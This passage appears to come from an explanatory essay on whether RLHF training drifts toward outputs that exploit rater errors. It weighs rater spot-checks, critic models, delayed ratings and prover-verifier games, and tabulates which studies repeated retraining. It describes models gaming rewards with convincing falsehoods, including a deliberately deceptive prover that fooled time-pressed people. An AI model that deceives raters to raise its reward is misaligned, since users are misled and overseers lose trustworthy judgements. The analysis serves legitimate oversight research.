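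If raters make any errors that a policy can exploit, perfect honesty doesn't earn the highest possible reward. It's less clear that training would find the strategy that does. Policies often fail to find available exploits. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the untrained model failed to find ways to exploit the judges' flaws. A model that has learned to answer honestly may also have little reason to change if honest answers nearly always score well. For Cotra, whether training would find the higher-reward strategy is the point on which evidence could change her mind. She would want researchers to predict correctly and repeatedly that a model would fail to use an ability it had, even though using it would be rewarded.

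Her concession about traps can be taken further. Suppose that a false but convincing answer earns one point more than an honest one, and that experts recheck one answer in 20 at random. If each falsehood they find scores more than 19 points below an honest answer, lying earns less on average than honesty. Lang and colleagues mention the related idea of mixing a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones. Such checks don't catch errors that the experts share, so Cotra's objection about the best-informed raters still applies, though to fewer cases.

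### Helping raters judge better

The statistical model gives a rough estimate of the gain from better judgement. With no learning error, an output scoring three standard deviations above average had a rater error of 0.67. Halving the standard deviation of the raters' errors, from 0.5 to 0.25, cuts that to 0.18 and raises quality from 2.68 to 2.91. Because of selection, improving the raters therefore helps more than the errors on a typical output would suggest.

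One aid for raters is a second model that points out faults. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that people preferred a trained critic's comments on naturally occurring programming errors to human comments 63% of the time. The critic also invented faults, but less often when it worked with a person. Whether such help stops drift depends on which errors survive training. Wen and colleagues observe that researchers had mostly not tested these aids on errors that mislead people, and those are the errors that repeated labelling would leave behind.

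Another approach is to delay the judgement. A customer who has just heard a confident recommendation is likely to be happy with it, but may feel differently once the product arrives without the promised feature. *RLHS* (2025) has evaluators rate the model's advice after seeing its simulated consequences, and reports better results than with immediate ratings. Raters see more of the facts this way without needing more expertise. The method suits advice that someone can act on better than, say, a historical claim with no practical consequences.

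A developer can also train the policy to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Over several rounds, they used the known answers to train a small verifier to recognise correct solutions. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and, in a separate role, incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepted. As the models' training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the solutions written to be correct.

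The same people became worse at judging the solutions written to deceive. This is some of the most direct evidence for the selection argument, because a verifier that improves each round leaves the deceptive model only the more convincing errors. But the researchers rewarded that model for being wrong. An ordinary policy can raise its score by being right, and the other half of the experiment suggests that rewarding a model for being right can make its work easier for people to check.

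### How few of these experiments repeat the retraining

Drift is a claim about what happens over many rounds, but most of the evidence comes from one.

| Study | Judgements used in training | Fresh judgements over several rounds | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Earlier human ratings, or two simple tests | No | Known answers and full test suites |
| Li and colleagues | Earlier human comparisons | No | Benchmarks |
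| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Yes | Measures of harmful behaviour |
| OpenAI's account of GPT-4o | Users' ratings, among other signals | One update | Testers, and users after release |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Known answers | Yes | Known answers |

None of these studies combined fresh human labels over several rounds with an independent check of quality. Two ran several rounds but replaced the human labels, one with simulated users and the other with correct answers. Bai and colleagues retrained on fresh human labels every week, but they compared the resulting policies mainly by crowdworkers' preferences.

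The missing experiment would take a lot of work but is feasible. The human evaluation by Wen and colleagues took 150 hours of people's time. Most of the extra work would be collecting labels to retrain the reward model in each round.
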